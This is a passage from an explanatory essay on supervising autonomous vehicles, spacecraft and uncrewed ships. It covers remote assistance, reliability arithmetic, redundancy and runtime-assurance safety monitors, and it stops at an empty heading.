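The companies' first argument is about attention. If Waymo assigned one person to watch each car in California, that person would see a remote assistance stop about once every 206 miles, or once in nearly 14 hours of driving at 15 mph. The person would have nothing to do for most of the shift, even allowing for shorter requests that the count leaves out. Watching every moving car in Waymo's February fleet would also take about 1,590 people, compared with the 70 on duty. In a shared pool, an agent answers one car and moves on to the next. Waymo adds that short interactions make it easy for a tired agent to log out, because the system passes their work to someone else.

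Their other main argument is that the vehicle handles immediate danger whether or not anyone answers. Waymo says it doesn't design its requests to help avoid collisions. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if an assistant never responds, for example by pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a request.

Markey's office sees these stops as evidence that the cars depend on people. The cars do need people to finish some journeys, but that is a much weaker dependence than needing a person to prevent a crash, provided the car can always reach a safe place by itself. Waymo evidently doesn't assume its cars always can, since it built its 2 mph tool for cars that have stopped short of the shoulder.

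Waymo also reports 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers the cars and agents together, so it supports the arrangement as a whole but doesn't show how much the agents contributed, or whether people watching continuously would have prevented some of the remaining crashes.

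Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, argues that remote assistance is ordinary support, not a sign that the technology has failed. It compares this to taxi drivers radioing their dispatchers in confusing situations and delivery drivers calling their companies when they can't work out whether they may use a loading zone. The analogy is fair, but it also shows the weak point of relying on the machine to ask for help, since a driver who misreads the sign and feels sure of it doesn't call anyone.

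### When the car is wrong and sends no request

Supervision by exception assumes that the machine can detect its own uncertainty. If the software misreads the scene but assigns that reading a probability of 99%, the car drives on without requesting help, and the agents have no reason to look at it.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a fleet misreads $m$ scenes a day. The cars send a request in a share $s$ of those cases, and the agent and software together put things right in a share $h$ of the requests. The number of uncorrected errors is

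$$m(1 - sh)$$

In an invented example, cars misread 100 scenes, request help in 80% of them ($s = 0.8$), and receive correct, timely help for 95% of those requests ($h = 0.95$). This leaves 24 errors, 20 because the car sent no request and four because the help was late or mistaken. Perfect agents with no delay would remove only those four. Raising $s$ to 0.9 would remove more than twice as many, even with the same agents.

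Companies can raise $s$ by making their cars request help at a lower level of doubt. Waymo already does this to some extent, since its cars sometimes send requests when the software could proceed. But more requests mean longer queues, and a lower threshold won't catch a wrong decision that the software rates as almost certainly correct. Catching those errors would require software that detects unfamiliar situations, which is a harder problem.

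The car's ability to reject advice has a related weakness. All seven companies say their software would refuse a dangerous suggestion. This is plausible when the danger is an object in the way, such as the cyclist, because the sensors can detect it whatever the agent says. It is less plausible when the car requested help because its software couldn't interpret the scene. Software that can't tell which lane the cones close can check that the suggested lane is clear, but it has no other sound basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board has already found that one Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

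Passengers can sometimes ask for help when the software doesn't. Waymo's riders can contact its support staff through the app or a screen in the car, and Tesla's operators respond to requests from riders as well as from the software. But Hubbard found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 were without a rider. If the software misreads a scene on those miles without detecting any uncertainty, there is nobody in the car to report the mistake, and staff in the operations centre aren't watching for it.

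## The view that the machine should manage without people, and the case for keeping a crew

Designers of spacecraft and uncrewed naval vessels plan for long periods without human attention. A driverless car that can't solve a problem can stop at the roadside until someone collects it, but nobody can collect a spacecraft on its way to a comet, and a vessel in mid-ocean may be a week's sailing from the nearest mechanic. Designers therefore fit spare equipment and write software that decides how to use whatever still works. People set the machine's goals and repair it if it returns.

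Spacecraft have to manage without people. Some ship designers go further and argue that a ship works better if nobody ever boards it at sea. Critics reply that a crew keeps the machinery running and that spare equipment can only partly replace the crew.

### Safe mode

When the New Horizons probe approached Pluto in July 2015, its radio signals took about four and a half hours to reach Earth, so even an instant reply to a fault report would have arrived about nine hours after the probe sent it. Engineers therefore give most spacecraft a safe mode, which resembles the fallback states that IMO wants for ships. If onboard checks find a serious fault, the software typically stops planned activities and switches off nonessential equipment. It then points the solar panels at the Sun and an antenna at Earth, and waits for commands.

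New Horizons entered safe mode ten days before it was due to pass Pluto, because its main computer was overloaded. Onboard software switched to the backup computer and restored contact. The probe still needed engineers on Earth to find the cause and get the observations running again, which they did in time for the flyby.

Safe mode suits a coasting spacecraft because the craft can usually wait for days without hitting anything, but a ship that shuts down its engines drifts with the wind, possibly onto rocks. Waiting is sometimes the wrong response in space too, because a probe that stops its engine halfway through the burn meant to put it into orbit will fly past the planet. Engineers therefore program the probe to continue that burn through many faults.

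### Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, including two meant to reduce the craft's dependence on people. One of these, Remote Agent, was software that controlled the craft for parts of several days in May 1999. Controllers normally send a spacecraft a timed list of commands, but they gave goals to Remote Agent, which planned the activities, carried them out and checked whether the equipment was responding as expected.

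The team simulated several faults. The software reactivated an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave a false reading, and switched to a way of steering that didn't use a thruster stuck in the off position. The last response is an example of reconfiguration, in which software changes how the remaining parts work together.

Remote Agent also had an unplanned fault. On the second day, it failed to shut down the main engine on schedule because two parts of the program were each waiting for the other, a timing error that ground tests had not revealed. Controllers noticed, stopped the experiment and ran a shorter version three days later, which met the remaining goals. Remote Agent could handle faults in the equipment it managed, but people had to step in when its own code failed.

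The other experiment, beacon monitoring, reduced the time that people spent listening. Onboard software assessed the craft's condition and transmitted one of four tones:

| Tone | What it told staff on Earth |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working, so there is no need to collect data |
| Interesting | Something worth knowing has happened, so make contact when convenient |
| Important | Make contact within a set time, or the craft may get worse or lose data |
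| Urgent | The craft has a serious fault it can't fix, so make contact at once |

A tone is much easier to detect than full telemetry, so staff could use a smaller antenna and book a longer session only when they needed one. But the tone is an extreme form of self-report, reducing thousands of measurements to one of four values. If the software wrongly signals that all is well, staff cannot detect the mistake from the tone. Nor can they tell from silence whether the craft has failed or is only pointing its antenna the wrong way.

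### A ship with no room for people

The most ambitious attempt to do something similar at sea is the No Manning Required Ship programme, or NOMARS, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The call for proposals, *No Manning Required, Ship (NOMARS)* (2020), draws on experience with an earlier vessel, Sea Hunter, which had shown that software could navigate. Maintenance now limited how long uncrewed vessels could stay at sea, because people had to do all of it, either on the water or in port. Designers also still included passages, lighting, displays and safety equipment for people who would rarely be aboard.

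DARPA asked for a ship with no provision for anyone on or inside it. It excluded new navigation software from the competition, so that companies would concentrate on the hull, the machinery and the means of keeping them working. Its goals included:

| Measure | Goal in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Time at sea without physical intervention | 12 months |
| Share of time the vessel is available | At least 0.9 |
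| Time at sea compared with time in maintenance | At least 3 to 1 |
| Range at 10 knots or more | At least 2,000 nautical miles before refuelling |
| Time holding position | At least 30 days between refuellings |
| Communications | Low bandwidth, with tolerance of blackouts |

At a ratio of 3 to 1, a ship that had spent 12 months at sea could spend up to four months in maintenance. DARPA allowed people to help the ship's software remotely with diagnosing faults and planning, and to control the ship remotely while it refuelled. They could not go aboard until it returned to its depot.

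DARPA planned a test that was less demanding than the goal. In one place, the 2020 call describes a final demonstration of at least 12 months, and in another, a three-month demonstration. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) shows that the agency planned on three months by the time it chose a design from the contractor Serco. The ship, which Serco called Defiant, still had to meet its full requirements at 15 knots or more after a year at sea. According to Naval News' *DARPA's NOMARS program looks to chart a course for future uncrewed vessels*, the contract was worth up to $68.5 million and the three-month demonstration was expected in late 2024 or early 2025.

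### Spare parts, and software to use them

Redundancy means having more equipment than the task requires, so a spare can take over when a part fails. Graceful degradation means a ship loses performance gradually as parts fail, rather than stopping altogether. DARPA suggested achieving both by replacing a few large engines with many smaller ones.

Suppose a ship needs 1,000 kilowatts to reach its top speed of 20 knots. If it has one 1,000-kilowatt engine and that engine fails, the ship stops. If it has five 250-kilowatt generators, it can lose one and still reach 20 knots. Losing a second leaves 750 kilowatts but reduces top speed by less than a tenth, because the power a hull needs rises roughly with the cube of speed. By the same rule, 15 knots takes only about 42% of the power needed for 20, so a designer who will accept 15 knots at the end of the year can let a lot of equipment fail before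 then.

Serco's design spreads power generation around the ship and adds large batteries, which can power the ship while another generator starts. Its propellers are on pods, and the main components are modular so that an ordinary yacht yard can repair them.

The ship also needs software to manage its equipment as parts wear out. DARPA asked for a network of sensors throughout the vessel, with software that would adjust how the ship used worn equipment and make its resources last until it returned to port. Serco brought in the company Metron to supply what Naval News calls a "digital chief engineer". In Marine Link's *NOMARS Puts New Officers in Charge* (2024), Gregory Avicola, who managed the programme, gave the example of a rudder whose actuator has deteriorated. The engineering software works out how the ship now handles and passes this to the navigation software, which can then manoeuvre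 more accurately, for example by starting turns earlier if the rudder has become slower.

Berenbaum describes a similar response to a cooling-water tank whose level is slowly falling. The software treats the drop as a leak, isolates the tank, switches to a reserve and notifies a remote operator, who can arrange a repair for when the vehicle returns. But if the level sensor has failed instead, the software isolates a sound tank and uses up the reserve unnecessarily. Berenbaum wants software to handle such faults by itself but would keep a person involved in other decisions, such as whether a damaged vehicle is worth recovering during a battle.

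### What Defiant has done at sea

Defiant is 180 feet long and weighs 240 metric tons before loading, more than twice the 100-ton class DARPA first had in mind. DARPA's public log, *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, describes its trials. Builders finished the ship in February 2025, and it reached the Pacific on 4 September to begin its endurance demonstration. It traveled more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, averaging about nine knots, and arrived at Port Hueneme, California.

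There the ship docked itself several times and reached nearly 20 knots. It also took on water through a refuelling probe with nobody aboard, to rehearse refuelling. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles and arrived in Long Beach at the end of September. Engineers spent the winter making changes "to improve reliability and robustness", and the ship returned to the water in February 2026. On 27 March it was in acceptance trials of improved navigation and machinery-control software.

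That entry was still the latest in late November 2026. The log includes no three-month voyage, and the longest stretch in it can't have lasted much more than two weeks. It also doesn't list equipment failures, so outsiders can't judge how much the redundancy was needed.

Defiant's machinery was also still changing. Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), published on 23 November, is a press release from Arc, an electric boat maker that DARPA had chosen to supply the ship's power management and electrical systems. Arc says its "self-healing" power system can resolve faults without people and start high-voltage equipment remotely, which once required a technician, and that the ship can stay at sea for up to 90 days. These are a supplier's claims about equipment it was still developing and installing 21 months after the ship was finished, and the new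 electrical system will need its own trials.

Other uncrewed boats have made voyages lasting days. Marine Link's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* reports the manufacturer's claim that its unescorted 38-foot boat set a record for its class. For two days, some 400 nautical miles offshore, the boat ran on one engine at a time to save fuel. This showed that it could hold its position on one engine, although both were healthy and the idle one could have been restarted. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* describes a longer trip, in which Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego. At ten knots, that would take a little over eight days.

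### The arithmetic of 90 days

A simple formula shows why a few good days say so little about three months. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the chance $R$ of getting through a time $t$ without one is

$$R = e^{-t/\text{MTBF}}$$

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. Ninety days is 2,160 hours. For a 90% chance of lasting that long,

$$\text{MTBF} = \frac{2{,}160}{-\ln 0.9} \approx 20{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

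or about 2.3 years. A full year at sea would require about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years. The 90% is only an example. DARPA's figure of 0.9 is for availability, the share of time that the vessel is fit for use, and a ship can be available 90% of the time while failing often, provided each repair is quick.

A ship with an MTBF of 20,500 hours has only a 37% chance of running that long without a failure. The table compares such a ship with one that fails every 500 hours on average.

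| Time without a failure | MTBF of 500 hours | MTBF of 20,500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One 12-hour night | 98% | 99.9% |
| 5 days | 79% | 99% |
| 90 days | 1% | 90% |
| One year | Practically zero | 65% |

Both ships would probably complete a five-day passage like Defiant's, but only the better one has a realistic chance of lasting 90 days. To be 90% confident that a design has at least a 90% chance of completing a 90-day voyage, testers would need to see 22 consecutive voyages of that length without a failure. That is more than five years of operation, although several ships could share it. For comparison, the company Leidos told ExecutiveBiz that its vessels and software had logged 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation, or about 1.6 years, in over a decade.

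A ship depends on many systems that all have to work, so each must be more reliable than the ship as a whole. If ten systems are essential and equally reliable, each needs an MTBF of about 205,000 hours, or 23 years, for the ship to reach 20,500 hours. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, although parts fail more often as they wear during the voyage.

Redundancy makes the target easier to reach. Suppose an engine has a mean time between failures of 5,000 hours, which gives it a 65% chance of lasting 90 days. If a ship has two such engines and can run on either one, the chance that at least one lasts is 88%. With three it is 96%. A ship can therefore be far more reliable than any one of its engines, provided the engines fail independently and the software detects each failure.

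### Eriksen's case for the crew

*Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance* (Eriksen, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Denmark, examined whether merchant ships could do without the people who maintain them. It draws on interviews, fieldwork and records from the Danish Maritime Authority and shipping companies including Maersk and DFDS.

The case studies of machinery partly support the designers, since more redundancy can significantly reduce the probability of failure on an unmanned ship. But Eriksen calls reliability "a very serious obstacle", partly because nobody can predict every failure and very little on such a ship can be repaired at sea. Designers fit spares for the parts they expect to fail, but a crew can also deal with a failure that nobody foresaw, perhaps by clamping a split pipe or making a part in the workshop.

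Repair also restores redundancy. In the earlier example, the ship's two engines had a 12% chance of both failing during the 90 days. If engineers on board can fix either engine within 24 hours, the ship loses both only if the second fails during the repair. The chance of that happening during the voyage is about 0.4%. An uncrewed ship that loses one engine in the first week has to run on the other for the remaining twelve weeks.

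Eriksen also looked at the work that crews do when nothing has broken. Data on crew sizes and interviews with crewing specialists suggested that only workload stops shipowners from cutting crews further. Records of planned maintenance and working time showed that, at least on large ships, much of this work is maintenance, which is hard to automate. Removing the crew doesn't significantly reduce the maintenance either, because filters still clog and valves still wear. Someone has to do the work at another time and place.

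Eriksen finds considerable potential for automating small ships, because maintenance is less of a barrier, but only limited potential for large ones. Cargo ships suit unmanned operation better than passenger ships, for safety reasons. Ships on fixed routes are easier to automate than ships whose routes depend on their next cargo.

### When the spares fail together

Eriksen also objects that dependent failures limit what redundancy can achieve. These include common-cause failures and cases where one part's failure makes another's more likely.

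Suppose a ship has two control channels, either of which can do the job, and each has a probability $p$ of 0.001 of failing during a voyage. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is $0.001^2$, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both. If $\beta$ is that shared fraction, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

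$$= 0.00005 + 0.0000009 \approx 0.000051$$

or about 51 in a million. A small shared fraction has made the loss of both channels some 50 times more likely.

A third channel hardly helps if the same causes disable all three. The probability falls only from 51 in a million to 50, because the extra channel protects against separate failures, which were already rare. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% in the two-channel ship would lower the probability to about 11 in a million. The designer should therefore spend the money on making the two channels more independent, for example with separate power supplies and different software, before buying a third.

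Many common causes can disable several of a ship's generators at once. Five generators may burn fuel from the same contaminated tank or draw cooling water through the same blocked inlet. If they are the same model, they may share a design flaw, and if they entered service on the same day, they may wear out at about the same time. An error in the software that switches between them could also leave working generators idle, much as Remote Agent's fault held up a working spacecraft. Having many small generators protects a ship well when one breaks, but isn't enough by itself to protect against any of these common causes.

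### Engine rooms that are already empty at night

Supporters of uncrewed ships can point out that many merchant ships already run their engine rooms with nobody inside. In these "periodically unattended machinery spaces", engineers work by day, make their checks in the evening and go to bed. Automatic controls run the engine overnight and start a standby pump if the working one fails. If a fault needs attention, an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin and on the bridge, and if nobody responds within a set time, a further alarm calls the other engineers.

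This is good evidence that ordinary ship machinery can run unattended for hours, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for months. In the table above, a ship with an MTBF of only 500 hours has a 98% chance of getting through a 12-hour night without a failure, and if something does fail, an engineer can be at the machine within minutes. The same ship has about a 1% chance of lasting 90 days without a failure.

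Each morning the engineers also find faults that never set off an alarm, such as a slightly leaking seal or a pump that sounds wrong. The machinery runs well at night after people have looked after it all day. Taking them away for three months would probably increase the failure rate, so a shipowner can't apply the rate recorded on a crewed ship to an uncrewed one.

### The designers' reply

NOMARS's designers accept that a conventional ship would do badly without its crew, so they started from scratch. In the programme's log, DARPA calls reliability without people on board "the new hardest problem". Defiant has no berths, galley or life-support systems, so it has none of their pumps and pipes to maintain. Designers can use the saved space and money for spare generators. They can also choose electric machinery with fewer moving parts, and seal delicate equipment away from seawater because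 nobody has to reach it during the voyage.

DARPA's plan would also move maintenance to port, which it compares to the way airlines and air forces maintain aircraft on the ground. Technicians in specialised depots would replace worn modules between voyages, using methods closer to an assembly line than to a dry dock. Some components would need to last only one deployment. For a small modular ship, this largely answers the point about workload, because a team ashore has better tools than a crew at sea and can work on many ships in turn.

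Leaving maintenance until port works less well for a large merchant ship. If four engineers each spend six hours a day on maintenance during a 30-day voyage, they do 720 hours of work. To fit that into a two-day port call, the owner would need 15 people working round the clock, and they couldn't take the engine apart and have the ship ready to leave at short notice. A longer stay would solve this, but a merchant ship earns nothing while it waits. Few shipowners would accept a ship that spends a quarter of its life in maintenance, as DARPA's ratio allows, though a navy may if the ship is cheap and no sailors are at risk.

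Defiant therefore conflicts less with Eriksen's findings than it first seems to, since it is tiny compared with most merchant ships and Eriksen expects small ships to be the easiest to automate. A completed 90-day voyage would be the first substantial evidence that the approach works even at that size, especially if DARPA published what failed during the voyage and which systems took over. The return to port would also be valuable, because technicians could open up the machinery and compare its actual condition with what the ship had reported.

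## The view that no machine should be the only source on its own condition

Technicians who open up a ship's machinery in port can compare its condition with the ship's own reports, but only after the voyage. Some safety engineers want this kind of check while the machine is running. They think something other than the main software, with its own sensors where possible, should be able to detect faults in the software or the equipment. This view is compatible with the other three because it concerns where the evidence comes from and leaves open who is in control.

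A machine's reports about itself need a separate check even when a qualified person supervises it. If a ship wrongly reports that its cooling water is flowing, a remote operator with no other evidence will believe it, and so will a second operator who reads the same display.

The case for an independent source is stronger when a machine's software learns from data. Before an aircraft flies, aviation regulators usually want evidence that engineers developed each component to a required standard. Engineers struggle to produce this evidence for a neural network because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends also checking such systems during operation, as long as they cannot be completely verified. A small program that only detects danger and stops the machine is much easier to verify than one that drives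 it.

### Heartbeats and watchdogs

The simplest independent monitor is a watchdog timer, a circuit that counts down and, if it reaches zero, restarts the computer or triggers a fallback state. Working software keeps resetting the count by sending a regular pulse, called a heartbeat. Suppose the software sends a pulse every 100 milliseconds and the timer runs for 300 milliseconds. If the software freezes just after a pulse, a car travelling at 10 metres per second will move three metres before the watchdog reacts.

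A heartbeat shows only that whatever sends it is still running. The pulse can continue after the navigation software has crashed if a separate clock in the computer generates it. Designers can avoid this by having the computer send the pulse only when every important task has finished on time. A watchdog monitoring that pulse could have detected Remote Agent's fault, in which two parts of the program waited for each other. But it can't detect wrong answers that arrive on time, such as a miscalculated ship's position.

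### Voting among channels

Designers can catch wrong answers by running several channels, each with its own sensors and software, and comparing their output. If two channels disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. A third channel can resolve the disagreement. If three speed sensors read 10.0, 10.1 and 14.0 metres per second, a voter that takes the middle value will use 10.1 and ignore the faulty reading.

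The vote fails only if at least two channels are wrong. If each is wrong with probability $p$ and they fail independently, the probability of this is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

For $p = 0.001$, that is about three in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a single channel. As with a ship's generators, a common cause of failure can remove most of the benefit. Three copies of the same program all contain the same programming errors, so voting among them won't catch those errors.

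Voting works best for quantities that have one correct value. One channel may steer left around a stopped lorry and another right, and both paths may be safe, but their average would take the car into the lorry. Designers can reduce such disagreements by making the channels more alike, but similar channels are more likely to make the same mistakes. Many designers therefore pair a capable channel, which normally drives, with a simple one that takes over if the first is about to do something dangerous.

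### A simple controller that can take over

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. The broader term is runtime assurance. A monitor checks for danger and triggers a switch that passes control from the complex controller to a backup.

The US Air Force has fitted a system of this kind to its F-16 fighters. The pilot flies normally until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then takes control and performs a fixed manoeuvre, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as rolling the aircraft and pulling up. The pilot gets control back once the flight path is clear of the terrain. The complex controller here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, and the monitor doesn't need to determine why the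 aircraft is descending.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as a formula, given here in slightly simpler notation:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{des}) \in C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the machine's present state, $u_{des}$ is the complex controller's proposed command and $u_b$ is the backup's command. The function $\phi$ predicts the machine's state one time step later if it follows the proposal. The machine follows the proposal only if the predicted state is in the safe set, $C_S$.

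The safe set should contain only states from which the backup can still keep the machine out of danger. A car that is five metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 metres per second is outside the set even though it hasn't crashed, because no controller can stop it in time.

Engineers often prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that proof, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions among simulated F-16s, even though the networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

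### When to brake, and what a bad sensor does

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the vehicle by 4 metres per second every second. The distance it needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 4} = 17.5 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must act before the obstacle is within the vehicle's stopping distance, which is 17.5 metres at 10 metres per second. If it checks ten times a second, the vehicle moves one metre between checks, so the monitor should switch to the backup when the gap falls below 18.5 metres. The stopping distance rises to 60 metres at 20 metres per second, or to 30 metres at 10 metres per second if a wet road halves the braking. The monitor therefore has to recalculate the distance as speed changes and assume the weakest braking that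 the designers expect.

The calculation depends on an accurate measurement of the gap. Suppose the range sensor reads five metres too high. When it reads 17.5 metres, the obstacle is 12.5 metres away. The vehicle covers five metres before the brakes act and slows over the remaining 7.5. It hits the obstacle at about 6.3 metres per second, or 14 mph, even though the monitor, the switch and the brakes all worked as designed.

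If the complex controller and its monitor share a sensor that gives the wrong distance, both may brake too late. Giving the monitor its own sensor makes this much less likely, because either one can then stop the vehicle when the other's sensor is wrong. But fog may still cause both sensors to fail if they are the same type.

A monitor can detect some faults with a single distance sensor. If the reading freezes at 20 metres while the vehicle drives forwards, the monitor can detect the fault because the distance should be shrinking. It can't detect a constant five-metre error this way, because the reading still falls by one metre every tenth of a second, as expected. Detecting that error requires another measurement of the distance.

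In *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose a different approach, in which the monitor doesn't have to interpret the scene. The main controller assembles evidence that its plan is safe, using sensor data that it can't forge, and a small monitor checks this evidence. Forgery protection can show that a reading came unaltered from the sensor, but not that the sensor measured correctly, so the sensor hardware is still one of the parts that people have to trust.

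### The aviation standard

The most detailed standard for this design is for uncrewed aircraft and comes from the standards body ASTM. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (current edition 2021) lets designers use software that they couldn't certify by traditional methods, including machine learning and components from the car industry. They must surround that software with parts that have passed a suitable level of assurance.

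One of these parts, the input manager, checks data before the monitor or backup may use them, and the backup may accept no other data. The input manager might reject a compass heading of 400 degrees because headings only go up to 360, or compare separate measurements for consistency. The switch may take instructions only from the monitor, so the complex controller can't overrule the monitor.

Designers must measure every delay, from the sensor's first reading to the end of the recovery, and must ensure that the system detects and handles failures in the monitor, switch and backup themselves. They must also work out the conditions the system covers. If there are several monitors and backups, this is

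$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

At least one monitor must be able to detect the danger, and at least one backup must be able to deal with it. If no backup can fly in fog, the system doesn't cover fog, even if a monitor works in it. ASTM forbids using the system outside the conditions it covers.

The standard allows a human to serve as the backup, but the backup's output must be available as soon as the monitor selects it. A remote operator would struggle to meet that condition over a link that sometimes drops out or while busy with another aircraft.

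### Tests with learned drivers

ASTM says runtime assurance lets companies upgrade the complex software after certification with few changes to the certificate. This would also help driverless-car companies, which retrain their software often. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested whether a monitor stays as useful when the driving software improves, in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022).

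Researchers trained a neural network to drive in a simulated city and saved five versions of it. A conventional program monitored the driving with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and could trigger emergency braking. The neural network didn't use the lidar. The team ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, recorded its actions, and replayed them with emergency braking available for the last two seconds before each crash. This showed which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

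In the default traffic, the monitor prevented 76% of the first version's crashes but only 57% of the last version's. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the results were:

| Version of the driver | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.96 | 71% | 0.278 |
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

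The fifth version crashed 26% less than the second when driving alone, but 18% more when both had the monitor. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes the monitor could have prevented anyway, and more of its remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

These cars crashed far more often than any company would accept on a road, and Terrosi and colleagues don't claim that the effect is common. But their results show that a company can't reliably estimate a new driver's crash rate by multiplying its error rate by the monitor's old failure rate. On average across all four traffic levels, that calculation would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%.

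The finding doesn't refute ASTM's reasoning. If a backup can rescue the vehicle from every state in the safe set, and the monitor always detects when the vehicle is about to leave that set, the guarantee holds whatever the complex software does. The lidar monitor missed some dangers and reacted too late to others, so its value depended on how often the driver caused each kind of danger. Any monitor with imperfect sensors has this problem to some degree, so companies should retest the whole vehicle after each update.

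In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) gave a mobile robot several verified backups and chose between them according to the situation. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that corrects a learned planner's output before the car follows it. The layer is part of the driving software, so it isn't an independent monitor. On 220 test routes, the layer cut collisions from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell by a larger proportion, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the cars also drove farther. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing a geometric check on whether the car's path was feasible raised collisions from 10 to 17.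 These results suggest that a simple check can help a learned planner, although more than five collisions per kilometre is still terrible.

### False alarms and extra parts

A monitor that brakes without good reason can cause accidents, since a car behind may not stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues left this risk out of their simulation, so their monitor could only help. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the cases where no crash was coming. The simulation ran ten steps a second, so if each step counts as a case, a rate of 0.6% comes to about 216 false alerts an hour. Many of these would belong to the same event, but passengers would still not tolerate so many.

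Frequent stops also tempt people to disable the monitor. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, warned in 2019 that factories often blame safety equipment for unwanted stoppages, which gives people an incentive to tamper with it. The association proposed ways for machines to keep running for a time after some faults.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several warnings in a row, but this delays the intervention. At ten checks a second, requiring three warnings instead of one adds 0.2 seconds, or another two metres for the car in the earlier example. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with a pedestrian in which one monitor measured the learned driver's uncertainty and needed three consecutive warnings before it could intervene. It never got three in a row, and the car hit the pedestrian.

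In another encounter, animals were crossing the road. A monitor that uses formulas for safe distances requested braking, but the software that chose between plans gave the driver's original plan a higher score. The car braked later and still hit the animals. ASTM's rule that only the monitor may command the switch would prevent this mistake. AutoAgent0's own system avoided both collisions, but two encounters are too few to estimate how often it would fail. It also relies on a large vision-language model, which is much harder to verify than a stopping-distance formula.

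The monitor, switch and backup are also extra equipment that can break, and a monitor that can take control can take it at the wrong moment. Keeping the monitor simple can also prevent the machine from doing its job. A simple monitor keeps the machine within wide safety margins, so it might stop a delivery robot from entering an alley only slightly wider than the robot. A designer who calculates the margins more precisely has a bigger program to verify. Jäger and colleagues switched between backups partly because a wider choice of backups lets the learned controller operate in more situations.

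Control may also pass rapidly back and forth between the monitor and the main controller, which engineers call chattering. As the braking car slows, it needs less distance to stop, so the monitor may return control almost at once. The main controller then speeds up and the monitor brakes again. Designers can prevent this by having the monitor wait until there are, say, five spare metres before it returns control. ASTM asks designers to avoid chattering and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, but doesn't specify one.

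These drawbacks are a reason to choose carefully what the monitor checks, but not a good reason to leave it out where a late stop could kill someone. A monitor that applies a single formula to readings from its own range sensor adds far less complexity than the learned driving system already has.

### Errors that no simple rule can catch

Many errors don't involve an imminent collision. A car that passes a stopped school bus may have a clear road ahead, so a stopping-distance monitor would let it continue. To detect the violation, the monitor would have to recognise the bus and its flashing lights, and determine whether the law requires a stop on that road. It would need perception software much like the driving system's, and that software would have many of the same weaknesses.

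*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing checks focus on collisions, staying on the road and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. It proposes also checking whether a command would take the vehicle into a restricted area or leave it unable to reach its required checkpoints within its remaining budget. Simple rules can cover some of this, because restricted areas can be marked on a map in advance.

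The problem is harder for ships because the collision regulations require a ship that has to give way to take "early and substantial action", which a person can interpret but a programmer can't directly turn into a number. Rajabally and Wylie point out in *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea* that the authorities wrote such rules for humans, and that autonomous ships can't apply them without some interpretation.

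A monitor could learn to recognise danger instead of following rules, but *EvoEye* (2026) warns that a monitor trained on a fixed set of drives may be unreliable for behaviour that is rare in those data. It proposes choosing which new simulations to collect based on the monitor's weaknesses. This may help with known gaps, but a school bus with an unusual light could still be missing from the training data of both the driver and the monitor.

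Designers therefore have to treat the main software as safety-critical wherever the monitor has no valid rule. A useful test is to imagine that this software is deliberately trying to cause an accident and knows the full design. Any accident it could still cause is one the monitor doesn't guard against.

### Evidence from outside

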